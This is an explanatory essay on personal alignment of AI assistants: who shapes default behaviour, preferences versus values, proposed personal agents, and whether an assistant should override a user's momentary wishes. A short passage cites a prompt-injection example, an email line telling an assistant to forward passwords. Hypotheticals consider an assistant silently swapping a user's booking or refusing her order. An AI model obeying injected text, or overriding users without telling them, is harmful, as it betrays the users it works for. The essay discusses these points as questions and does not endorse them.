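# Personal alignment: AI assistants that serve each user's own values

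## What does it mean to align an AI assistant with one person?

Personal alignment means adapting an AI assistant to the values, preferences and style of one user. An assistant here means an AI system, built on a language model, that answers and acts for the person using it, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Alignment in general means making an AI system pursue the goals or values that people intend it to. Companies have mostly aligned their assistants with a single set of norms for everybody. Personal alignment starts from the individual, which raises the question of which aspects of that person the assistant should fit.

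### Where the shared defaults come from

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation of six model families from five companies and describes the usual course of training. Developers first train the model on huge amounts of web text, from which it learns fluent language and a good deal of knowledge. They next train it on questions paired with answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Then, in alignment training, people compare alternative replies and the developers train the model to favour the kind people liked better.

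Aligning an AI assistant can involve only a small group of people. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI hired 40 contractors using a screening test. The contractors wrote sample replies for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's replies to about 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a reward model, a second program that gives each reply a score predicting how highly the contractors would rate it. They then trained the language model to produce replies that scored well.

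Contractors preferred the replies of a model tuned this way to those of an untuned model more than a hundred times its size, and raters who had supplied no training data preferred them at about the same rate. Still, the team wrote that it had fitted the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and did not claim to have captured human values in general.

The number of people who contribute to a dataset can also overstate how many of them substantially shaped it. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, point out that five contractors produced half the data for one OpenAI system and roughly 20 workers produced 80% of the data for an Anthropic one. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". In their view, such models are already personalised to these workers, who are strangers to the eventual users.

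Companies have since relied more on feedback from AI models. A developer writes down the objectives, a model generates replies that follow them, and those replies become training material. This shifts influence from raters to whoever writes the objectives. Chalkidis found that all the developers aim at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but that their documents often leave unclear who chose these aims and rarely explain what should happen when the aims conflict. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

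The same document defines a default as the assistant's "best guess" at how to behave when nobody has stated a preference. Tone and style can shift with cues in the conversation, while truthfulness and objectivity hold unless the user explicitly asks for something else. No user can override a small set of hard rules. Everyone therefore starts with the same defaults, and anyone who wants something different has to ask for it.

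Suppose that seven raters in ten like gentle answers and three like blunt ones. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, write the shared target as an average over users:

π_s(y | c, h) = E_u[π_p(y | u, c, h)]

Here y is a reply, c the context, u a user and h the universal values, such as honesty, that apply to everyone. The right-hand side averages the replies that each user would prefer. An assistant that matched this average exactly would be blunt three times in ten, at random, regardless of who the user was. Training against a single score can serve the minority even less well, because the gentle reply scores higher and the assistant may stop giving blunt replies altogether. In both cases, the three people who want bluntness cannot count on getting it.

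People disagree about more than an AI's tone. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers, from people in 75 countries, to the question of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other theme reached a quarter. Even the people who asked for truth meant different things by it: some wanted expert consensus with sources, others wanted every side of the argument, and a few wanted unpopular views that they thought others were suppressing. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% were for it and 33% against. The variety of views is hard to doubt, but the proportions are rough, because people wrote what was on their minds, in 40 words on average, and the two human coders agreed only moderately on how to classify the answers (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is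 chance).

### Adding the user to the model

Ruth, a hypothetical user, wants blunt answers, gives a tenth of her income to her church and is trying to drink less. A default assistant has none of this information.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, define personalised alignment as making what a large language model writes depend on which person is using it. They express the idea by changing one term in the basic equation of a language model. An ordinary model works with

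p(w_t | w_1, ..., w_(t-1))

which is the probability of the next word, w_t, given all the words before it. Multiplying these probabilities together, word by word, gives the probability of a whole passage. Under personalised alignment the expression becomes

p(w_t | w_1, ..., w_(t-1), U_i)

where U_i stands for the user. With the first expression, two people who type the same words face the same probabilities, and only chance makes their replies differ. With the second, the same words can lead to different replies because different people typed them. The differences also build up, since each word the model picks becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next.

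The definition does not specify what U_i contains. It might be a page of notes about Ruth that the software places before every conversation, or a set of numbers that a system has learned from her ratings. If it is a page of notes, U_i is more text before w_1, and a user could get the same effect by pasting the notes into each conversation herself.

Conditioning on a user also does not guarantee that she benefits. An assistant that used its knowledge of Ruth's drinking to sell her wine would still fit the equation. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that personalised alignment gives people outcomes they would endorse on reflection as in their best interest.

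They also separate adapting a model from selecting one, comparing the two to a bespoke suit and one off the rack. Ruth could go to a marketplace of ready-made models and pick a chatbot built for Christians. It might handle her giving well, but it would have no information about the drinking and might be much more soothing than she likes. In practice the two approaches share many benefits and risks, particularly when the ready-made model serves a small community. Adapting a model to a field such as medicine or law is a separate practice, which Kirk and colleagues (2023) call customisation.

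### Style, preferences, values and interests

A reply's style is its length, tone and level of technical detail. Ruth wants short, direct answers. Mistakes about style do little harm, because she notices them at once and can complain.

A preference is what a person would choose between given options at a given moment. Offered wine or mineral water at seven on a Friday evening, Ruth will often take the wine. Preferences appeal to engineers because software can observe choices. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, sets out why they make a poor target on their own:

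- Many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour, so inferring someone's goals from their choices is unreliable.
- Everyday choices reveal little about rare situations such as emergencies.
- People choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or an excessive pull towards the immediate reward.
- People who have had little often learn to want little.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that observed preferences are not enough for robust alignment.

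A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges choices, including their own. Ruth's resolve to drink less is a value in this sense because it makes her count Friday's wine as a lapse. Her giving rests on another value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) distinguishes values from preferences, which depend on how a person currently understands the options, and from goals, which are often strategies for pursuing a value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that people construct their preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence about values even though they are the wrong target for alignment. But this evidence can mislead. A system that saw only Ruth's bar bills would conclude that she likes wine and miss that she wishes she drank less.

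People can also be wrong about what they value, or may never have thought it through. Considered values are the ones a person would endorse after reflection and with good information.

Interests are what is good for a person, whether or not she wants it. Gabriel lists health, security, shelter, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth among the usual candidates. Drinking less serves both Ruth's values and her interests. Her tithe is a harder case, because if she falls behind on her rent, her interest in a secure home conflicts with her commitment to the church. An assistant that considered only her finances would tell her to stop giving, while one that served her values would first look for the money elsewhere. Even her interests don't settle the question in favor of stopping, since autonomy is one of the interests on Gabriel's list.

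### Following instructions and serving values

Ruth tells her assistant to book the usual place, a wine bar, for Friday. An assistant that simply follows instructions books it. One that works from her values might ask whether she would rather go somewhere else this time, or might book a restaurant without telling her. Switching to a restaurant fits what she has said about drinking, but doing so without telling her is also the option most likely to annoy her, perhaps rightly.

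Developers have moved somewhat beyond literal obedience. In October 2026, OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. The new text also limits that judgement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that the assistant may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but may not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually think "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz reads this as a duty to warn people about a mistake and then let them make it. In Ruth's case, the rule favours asking her about the wine bar and then booking whatever she says.

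Personal alignment requires an assistant only to serve a person's values, not to share them. If an assistant shared Ruth's commitment to her church, it would pursue the tithe for its own sake and might continue after she left. An assistant that serves her values treats them as facts about her and stops acting on them when she changes her mind.

### One request, two answers

Suppose Ruth writes that she has just received a bonus of £2,000 after tax, and asks what to do with it and how to celebrate with friends on Friday.

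A default reply might congratulate her, say that the best choice depends on her circumstances, and discuss expensive debts, an emergency fund, her pension and a treat. It might also suggest a cocktail bar for Friday and offer to draw up a budget. This would be sensible advice for a stranger.

A short, personally aligned reply could suggest giving £200 to the church, using the rest to clear the credit card, and saving whatever is left. It could recommend booking the Thai restaurant for Friday, since it has decent alcohol-free drinks. It could also ask whether the user calculates their tithe before or after tax, because £200 is too little if it is before.

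The brevity comes from Ruth's style, and the £200 and the choice of restaurant come from her values. Paying off debt appears in both replies because it is based on an interest she shares with nearly everyone. Her taste for wine, which her past orders would show, does not affect the second reply. The closing question is there because it is unclear which income "a tenth of her income" refers to.

If Ruth had included the three facts about herself in her message, a default assistant could have written something very similar. Personal alignment saves her from having to repeat them. It makes the most difference with facts she would never think to include. For example, few people would mention how much they drink when asking about a bonus.

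### Benefits and risks

Kirk and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of the possible benefits and risks of personalised models, based on earlier lists of AI harms, research on social media and recommender systems, and experiments in steering language models. The taxonomy appeared in May 2024, three months after OpenAI announced a memory function for ChatGPT, so its entries are mostly forecasts. They listed benefits beside risks because the two are often connected (people may rely too much on a very useful assistant), and they did not rank the entries by likelihood or severity. The paper also proposes three tiers of limits, set by the law, the provider and the user respectively.

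| Level | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency: fewer prompts to reach a result | Effort: unpaid work in giving feedback |
| Individual | Usefulness: replies that meet the user's needs | Dependency: over-reliance and addiction |
| Individual | Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of the user's biases |
| Individual | Autonomy: control over how the model behaves | Profiling: assumptions drawn from group traits |
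| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Anthropomorphism: unhealthy attachment |
| Individual | | Loss of privacy |
| Society | Inclusion and accessibility | Unequal access |
| Society | Diversity and representation | Polarisation |
| Society | Democratisation and participation | Malicious use, such as fraud or disinformation |
| Society | Labour productivity | Labour displacement |
| Society | | Environmental costs |

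## What would a loyal AI agent for every person look like?

The idea of giving each person their own AI is older than ChatGPT. Most people who propose it want a personal agent, an assistant that acts over time on one person's behalf, for example by buying, booking or negotiating. They disagree about whether the agent should serve or imitate its user, and about who should run it.

### Individual wills and personal universes

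OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges. Its founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) reproduced that wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) also quoted it. The copy on OpenAI's website now omits "safely".

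The statement contained no design for such an AI, but the two co-chairs explained their thinking to the journalist Steven Levy. In the interview, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, Elon Musk thought many AIs were probably better than a few and liked the idea of tying them to individual will. Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI* quotes Sam Altman contrasting individual empowerment with "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". The mission in OpenAI's *Charter*, which followed about two years later, is to ensure that highly capable AI "benefits all of humanity", and it does not mention individual will.

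If each AI carries out its own user's will, the AIs will clash wherever their users do. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) treats these conflicts as the hardest part of alignment. Aligning a very powerful AI with humanity would mean learning what each person values, merging those values into one set, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first step and argues that the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests.

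Part of the case for giving each person their own AI agent comes from research on voting, including work on Condorcet's paradox. Suppose three people rank what a shared AI should protect first. The first person's order is faith, family, freedom. The second's is family, freedom, faith, and the third's is freedom, faith, family. Two of the three prefer faith to family, two prefer family to freedom, and two prefer freedom to faith. Whatever the AI protects first, a majority would rather it protected something else first.

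Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a separate simulated world instead of merging everyone's values. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would run each world and keep adjusting it to that person's values. People might live there as software copies of themselves, or keep their bodies while robots fed and cleaned them. The other inhabitants would be characters with no inner life. A user could be a king, a slave or a villain, and could undo anything they regretted. If the AI running one world failed, the damage would stay inside that world.

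The paper acknowledges that people who want to control others might try to sabotage other people's worlds, and that some system would still have to divide physical resources among the worlds. People can disagree about who gets how much, so this brings back part of the problem the scheme was meant to avoid.

Yampolskiy also claims that the arrangement is better for everyone except those who want others to have less suitable worlds, but this seems wrong. Ruth gives to her church because she wants to help people, and a simulated congregation with no inner life gains nothing from her money. She could share a world with real people, which Yampolskiy allows, but then each of them would have a world that fits them less closely. Anyone whose values are mostly about other people would find this compromise hard to avoid.

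### An agent that works all day

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants to give people a superintelligence of their own. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, from July 2025, he described an AI that "knows us deeply" and helps each person reach their goals, be a better friend and become who they aspire to be. The AI would get much of its context from glasses that capture what the wearer sees and hears. He contrasted this with a future in which a central AI automates all valuable work and people live on handouts from its output.

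Zuckerberg gave more detail a year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). The agent would work around the clock on its user's relationships, health, career, finances, home and hobbies. His own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train and gives him feedback. His daughter likes baking, so each weekend the agent plans a recipe for the two of them, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions while they bake. He also promises everyone a tutor with "a PhD in every subject", and a private mode in which even Meta could not see the user's information.

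Zuckerberg defines alignment as making an agent share its user's goals and values instead of the company's, within legal and safety limits. He also expects people with equally capable agents to keep one another in check.

Part of this is already on sale. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an agent for adults in the United States (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). People message it in its own app or on WhatsApp. It can send an email, book travel or draw up a year's exercise plan, and Meta says it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. It runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, which also stores the user's data. The Jerusalem Post's *Zuckerberg launches 'personal superintelligence' plan, Muse agent* reports that it can also make payments.

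Zuckerberg promises free versions for billions of people. Those who want more computing power would buy it in a continuous auction, which he says would give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". But an auction measures value by what people will pay, which depends partly on how much money they have. Suppose Ruth would pay £5 for her agent to compare every mortgage on the market, and a property investor would pay £50 for the same computing power. If there is only enough for one of them, the investor gets it, even if Ruth would benefit far more. Ruth would still have the free version, but Zuckerberg does not say how much it would do.

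Meta also has financial reasons to want this future. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that billions of people would have a personal agent within five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*, describes the prediction as a business plan, since Meta needs new revenue to justify its AI spending.

### An agent that imitates its user

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025) proposes replacing the assistant with a "guardian angel", a language model that emulates one person. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, published the essay in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. The model learns to predict what that person would write, choose or refuse, and acts accordingly. The user decides what is worth doing and answers the hard questions, like the board of a company, while the emulation and the agents under it do the work.

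The argument for loyal AI agents starts from the principal-agent problem in economics. One person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal cannot fully check. For instance, an estate agent on commission may push a seller to accept a low offer because a quick sale pays the agent almost as well as a good one. Gwern thinks chatbots put everyone in the seller's position, because the companies that own them profit from advertising and subscriptions, and stand to profit far more from replacing workers than from helping them.

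An agent that had Ruth's own personality, values and preferences would have no interests that conflict with hers, so Gwern argues that she could trust it as far as she trusts herself. Gwern says this solves the problem only "weakly" and does not present it as a solution to AI alignment in general. But copying one person who is available to answer questions is much easier than working out what is good for everybody. The angel asks when it is unsure, and Gwern expects this to be enough for more than 99% autonomy.

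Today's chatbots are a poor starting point for emulating a person, because alignment training has fixed them in a single helpful character. Gwern found that GPT-3, a model from 2020, seemed to understand "Gwern" better than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model is vastly more capable. Gwern therefore proposes starting with a model that can still write in many voices and training it on one person's emails, chats and other records. The training would continue with every correction the person makes, because a chatbot that works from notes may repeat a mistake in the next conversation.

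The angel would also screen everything that reaches its user. Gwern got the idea from a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to spot phone scams and had her daughter screen every call. Gwern expects most people to need similar help as AI makes deception easier. Gwern also speculates that an emulation might be harder to hijack than a chatbot. An ordinary model can mistake a line in an incoming email, such as "forward all passwords to this address", for an instruction from its user. An emulation of Ruth would presumably read the line as Ruth would, as an odd request from a stranger.

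The great-aunt's story also points to a weakness in the plan. Her daughter could protect her because the daughter's judgement differed from hers. A faithful copy of the great-aunt would have fallen for the same calls. Gwern wants an angel that matches its user's output "but with higher quality". Extra knowledge and computing power would certainly help it recognise a scam, but then the user would be trusting the parts of the angel that are not a copy.

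Gwern's rules for the project leave little room for a provider's preferences. The angel must amplify its user and never replace them, must not steer them in ways that don't come from the user, and should help them develop their own ideals. It should be able to be profane or rude if its user is. Time the user spends with it counts against it.

This would be expensive. Training a model as it runs costs at least three times as much as just running it, and Gwern advises designers to aim for a system that costs more than $1,000 a month. A startup would sell it first to people such as chief executives and researchers, then lower the price. The system would run on tamper-proof servers, with encrypted connections and a way for users to check what software is running.

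Gwern planned a first prototype for summer 2026, using about a gigabyte of text that includes over a million of Gwern's own chat messages. The goal is a hundredfold rise in output, from less than one good essay a month to as many as three a day. An early sign of success would be turning a one-sentence topic into an essay that Gwern could publish without heavy revision. Gwern rates the proposal as "possible", a middling grade on the site's confidence scale.

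### Serving and emulating

An agent can serve Ruth by doing what is good by her standards, or it can emulate her by doing what she would do. The two approaches usually lead to the same action, and when they do, emulation has advantages. An agent that emulates Ruth can reply to her friends in her own blunt style and make many small choices that she would never think to explain.

They differ on Friday evening. Ruth's messages show that she has suggested the wine bar most weeks for years, so an accurate emulation would suggest it again. Her messages may also show that she regrets it, and a good emulation would predict that too. But accuracy alone doesn't determine whether the agent should act like the Ruth who orders the wine or the Ruth who wishes she hadn't. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels* made the general point that people's obsessions, aspirations, stated preferences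 and actual choices conflict. Gwern's answer is to ask the user, which is sensible, but the agent is then relying on Ruth's considered values, as a good assistant would.

Emulation also handles a change of mind differently. An emulation would have learned to care about Ruth's tithe from years of her words, so it would have to unlearn that commitment if she left her church. Constant retraining should help, but nobody has shown how quickly it would work.

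Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* describes another kind of guardian angel, which serves its user without copying them. It would warn people before a decision they might badly regret and help them work out what they really want. This is closer to what the great-aunt's daughter did. One system can also combine the two approaches. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* considers "digital duplicates" that encode a user's values and then advise that user.

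### Private intelligence and personal advocates

Even a loyal agent could harm its user if someone else could read the information it holds about them. Alex Komoroske, who runs the software company Common Tools, puts this problem first in Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*. Komoroske wants everyone to have a "Private Intelligence" that works only for them. People could share the same underlying models, which are too costly to build for each person, but each would own their context, the memories and personal details the model draws on. Nobody else could see this context, and users could take it to another service.

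The company that supplies the model would have no record of Ruth's drinking, and she could change companies without explaining herself again. But the model has to process her details to use them. Gwern's tamper-proof servers are one way to keep those details hidden from the company while the model processes them.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, another essay on the same blog, Krier proposes a "personal advocate" that deals with others on the user's behalf. It would act as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to put the client's interests first. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, builds on the economist Ronald Coase. Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private agreement if bargaining were cheap and easy. It rarely is, so governments make general rules instead. Agents that negotiate in a split second might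 make such private agreements practical.

Suppose a child on Ruth's street has asthma. The parents' agent announces a high price for diesel lorries to use the street. A lorry's agent compares this with the cost of a detour and either pays or goes round. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, all the agents drop their prices to clear the way. In another of Krier's examples, a health insurer offers a lower premium if the customer's agent discourages sugary purchases, and a drinks company responds with a discount on something healthier. Ruth might welcome a similar deal on alcohol, if she didn't mind her insurer knowing why.

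Some residents may demand absurd sums to block a new building. Krier suggests that they form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the answers into a single offer at a common price. Krier argues that residents would then do best to answer honestly, because exaggerating could prevent the deal without increasing anyone's share. This holds only if no single answer can move the common price much, which is doubtful on a street of ten houses. For matters such as a neighbourhood's character, Krier would give each person an equal vote so that the rich could not outbid everyone else.

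Some people now want to build such agents. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, imagines agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate for people and keep adjusting to their preferences. Sosebee (2026), in *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, takes up Krier's proposal under the name "automated personal advocate" and sketches its parts. Developers could give a model information about the user's values, train it on data about those values, or do both. A separate system would then update the advocate as the user's values changed. Sosebee offers this as a framework for discussion and considers the central problem, aligning an AI with one person's values, largely unsolved.

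### The visions compared

A dash marks a point without a clear answer.

| Vision | Serves or imitates? | Who runs it? | Protects the user from | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of individual wills (OpenAI, 2015) | Serves | — | A single all-powerful AI | Donors, for the research |
| Personal universes (Yampolskiy) | Serves, by building a world around the user | A superintelligence | Other people's conflicting values | — |
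| Personal superintelligence (Meta) | Serves | Meta | Institutions with stronger AI | Meta for the free version; users for extra computing power |
| Guardian angels (Gwern) | Imitates | A startup, on tamper-proof servers | Scams, manipulation and replacement by AI | Users, at over $1,000 a month to begin with |
| Private intelligence (Cosmos Institute) | Serves | Shared providers, with context that the user owns | The provider | — |
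| Personal advocate (Krier; Sosebee) | Serves | — | Costs that other people and companies impose | — |

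## Does personal alignment make people freer and better served?

People who want everyone to have a personal agent usually argue that it would be more useful than a shared assistant and would give people more control over their own lives. These are separate claims, since a tool can be very useful to someone while taking decisions out of their hands, or be fully under their control and do them no good.

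### The usefulness argument

The usefulness argument has four premises:

1. People who send the same request often want different replies.
2. A default gives them all much the same reply, so it must fail many of them.
3. An assistant can find out which reply a particular person wants.
4. People are better served when they get the reply they want.

The first premise is secure. Kirk and colleagues give the example of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that favoured Western and American customs when someone asked it what a wedding looks like. They point out that people need different information as well as different styles. A tutor should know what the pupil has already learned, and a financial adviser should know the client's budget.

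The second premise is weaker than it looks, because a default assistant can ask a question, offer two versions or pick up cues. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often phrase their wishes conditionally, for example that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A shared default can follow that instruction. Only 12% of the people in their data asked for any customisation, and some of those only wanted the assistant to sound different for work and for storytelling, which the survey question had invited them to mention. About 1% rejected personalisation outright. Still, people who have never used a personalised assistant may not think to ask for one.

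The third premise sets a demanding standard. In the earlier case, seven people in ten like gentle answers and three like blunt ones, so an assistant that is always gentle pleases 70% of them. If all mistakes are equally bad, an assistant that guesses each person's taste does better only if it is right more than 70% of the time. Where 95% of people want the same thing, it must be right more than 95% of the time. Personalisation therefore helps most where people are divided and there are clear signals of what each person wants.

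The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. When a is exactly 0.7, the assistant pleases as many people as the default does. But people who like bluntness now get it 70% of the time instead of never, and the others are no longer certain to get the style they like.

The usual ratings give an assistant little evidence for guessing a user's values. *Value Drifts* (2025) examined two standard datasets of rated replies and found that the preferred and rejected replies differed mostly in length, tone and writing style. An assistant could learn from such ratings that Ruth likes short answers, but not that she gives to her church.

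The fourth premise holds for most requests. For example, someone who wants a recipe in grams is better served by getting it in grams. The premise is doubtful when people want something in the moment that they had earlier decided against.

### The autonomy argument

The second argument is about who is in charge:

1. Running one's own life includes control over the tools one uses to decide and act.
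2. No outside party should settle what a good life is for a competent adult.
3. A shared default builds in somebody else's view of how to live.
4. A personally aligned assistant works from the user's own view.

Kirk and colleagues admit that autonomy may seem an odd benefit to claim for personalisation, since much research describes how nudges and targeted advertising reduce it. They compare personalisation to letting social media users choose which legal content they see.

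Other supporters mean a different kind of autonomy. Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, argued that a moral AI tailored to one person would make that person more autonomous by helping them overcome their psychological limitations. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a shopper who cares about animals and wants eggs that are truly free range, but has no time to investigate and goes by the picture on the box. An AI adviser that had checked the farms would let the shopper act on a principle they already hold.

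If an assistant inferred Ruth's standards without telling her and acted on them very accurately, she would live more as she means to but have less say over how that happens. The first premise requires settings she can change. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) suggests letting users choose how far an assistant adapts to their views and giving them a version that does not adapt at all. So the autonomy argument supports a shared assistant with adjustable settings at least as strongly as one that learns silently.

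Personalised advice has an advantage over advice from a fixed creed. Benjamin Lang, a philosopher at Oxford, points out in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* that people have little reason to pick a Calvinist or utilitarian adviser unless they already lean that way. Such an adviser would also keep defending the same creed however much its user changed, whereas one that starts from the user's values can adapt.

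The fourth premise assumes that the user has one view to work from. Often she has several.

### An order for wine on a bad evening

In March, Ruth asks her assistant to help her drink less and to refuse any weeknight request for alcohol. On a Tuesday in May, her manager criticises her in front of her team. That evening she tells the assistant to order two bottles of red wine and forget what she said in March.

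*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with almost the same case, in which Alice bans unhealthy food and later asks for a takeaway. The principle that no outsider should decide what a good life is does not help here, because both instructions come from the user.

The simplest policy is to grant Ruth's momentary wish and order the wine. This treats her as an adult and requires no theory about her. But *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research showing that people give immediate rewards too much weight and often plan to resist something, then give in.

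A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the wine is worth 6 to Ruth on the evening she drinks it and costs her 8 the next day in bad sleep and regret. Suppose too that she gives anything in the future only 60% of its full weight. On Sunday, when she thinks ahead to Tuesday, both the pleasure and the cost are in the future:

0.6 × 6 − 0.6 × 8 = −1.2

She decides against it. On Tuesday evening the pleasure is immediate and only the cost is in the future:

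6 − 0.6 × 8 = +1.2

She orders the wine. She has learned nothing new and her values are the same as on Sunday, so her message on Tuesday is weak evidence that she has changed her mind.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave a deeper reason to doubt that Tuesday's wish should decide the matter. His 1971 account, summarised in Pomona College course notes, distinguishes desires for things, such as wine, from desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that craving. If the addict then takes the drug, they can sensibly claim to have acted against their own will. For Frankfurt, people have free will when they can make sure they act on the desires they want to act on. He contrasts the addict with a "wanton", who has conflicting desires but does not care which one they act on. An assistant that only tracks Ruth's choices treats her as a wanton,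 because it ignores which desires she wants to act on.

Frankfurt's view may not support a refusal, even though refusing would fit Ruth's stated value. He also thought that people lack this freedom when the match between their will and their deeper desires is not their own doing. If software blocks the order, Ruth stays sober but wants the wine as much as before. The refusal is partly her own act because she asked for the block in March, but she also withdrew that request.

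Her considered values look like a better guide than either message. Ideal-adviser theories in ethics similarly hold that what is good for a person is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of that person would want for them. Giubilini and Savulescu work from a related figure, Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". This imagined judge knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all at once, has no stake or passion, is consistent and is otherwise normal. Firth used the observer to explain what moral statements mean for everybody. Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial adviser instead starts from the individual's principles, so its advice takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

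But the fully informed Ruth does not exist, so somebody has to decide what she would want. Lang notes that people's pictures of who they want to be are often incomplete, romanticised or contradictory. Ruth might want to be someone who hardly drinks and also the friend who always opens a bottle when people come round. A wiser Ruth could settle this either way. A company or model that chose for her would be deciding part of what a good life is for her, which the autonomy argument rules out. *Recommended Selves* (2026) adds that, over a lifetime, people partly define their desires about their own desires rather than discover them. There may not yet be a settled answer for even a perfect assistant to find.

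The last candidate is Ruth's future self. This works well over one night, because Ruth on Wednesday morning is a good judge of Tuesday's wine, but it is much harder over ten years. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the person its user will become. The paper draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences transform a person's values. An assistant mostly cannot foresee these changes, and if it holds people to their present values, it may keep them from having the experiences. In the paper's simulations, simulated people did worse the more strongly the AI anchored to their old preferences, although faster updating could offset some of the harm. The simulations do not measure how much anchoring harms real users.

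Researchers can avoid this question in an experiment by deciding in advance which of a person's goals or preferences is genuine, but an assistant serving real users isn't given that answer. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), each test scenario gives a person a genuine long-term goal and a conflicting present preference, and the assistant is assigned to serve the goal.

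### The anchoring problem

Suppose Ruth goes further that evening and tells the assistant that drinking less no longer matters to her. The assistant must then choose between her earlier values and her current ones, which Lang calls the anchoring problem. It can "drop anchor" and keep to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values she holds now. The first policy could hold Ruth to values she has outgrown, and the second would let any bad mood change which values the assistant serves.

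Lang imagines an adviser that keeps two models of its user, one of the person as they are and one of the person they hope to become. Its advice aims to narrow the gap. A lapsed vegetarian staying with a generous host asks whether to eat the meat on offer. The adviser appeals to the user's vegetarian ideals, and the user replies that this is not who they are. There are three possible explanations:

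- The adviser misunderstood the user from the start.
- The user's values have really changed.
- The user still holds the old values but denies it, out of weakness of will or poor self-knowledge.

Honest users with good self-knowledge can separate the first two cases themselves, by explaining that they never held the value or no longer hold it. The third case is difficult because a person making excuses will use exactly the same words.

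Lang suggests that guilt, or a sense of having betrayed oneself, is a sign of weakness of will, while a feeling of distance from the old value is a sign of real change. Lang adds that a sudden, large and unexplained change needs more support than a small one with a clear motive. By these tests, Ruth's message looks like an excuse, because she sent it within hours of a humiliation and gave no reason. If she instead wrote on a quiet Sunday in July that counting glasses had made her anxious and that she was happy with two on a Friday, the assistant should believe her.

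These signs can also be misleading. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery but believes this is wrong and feels guilty about it. An adviser that took guilt as proof of weakness would have urged him to turn Jim in. Lang uses the case to show that an impulse someone feels guilty about is sometimes the beginning of a better value.

Lang's solution is "co-reasoning". The adviser asks the user what has changed, compares the change with earlier times when the user found a value hard to live by, and explains any doubts it has. It can decline to revise its model of the user until the user gives some support for the change, but it does not veto what the user does.

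Even so, a person who must persuade software that her values have changed has lost some of the control that personal alignment should give her, according to the autonomy argument. Lang replies that the person only has to show that her values changed, not defend the new ones. But Lang concedes that people who explain why they gave up an old outlook easily end up defending the new one.

The assistant can act on Ruth's request without changing its record of her goals. It could order the wine on Tuesday but keep "wants to drink less" in her user profile, the stored information about her, until she confirms on a calmer day that her goal has changed. This keeps the goal in place after a single lapse if her message was only an excuse, though she has to repeat herself once if she meant it.

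### Preferences formed under deprivation

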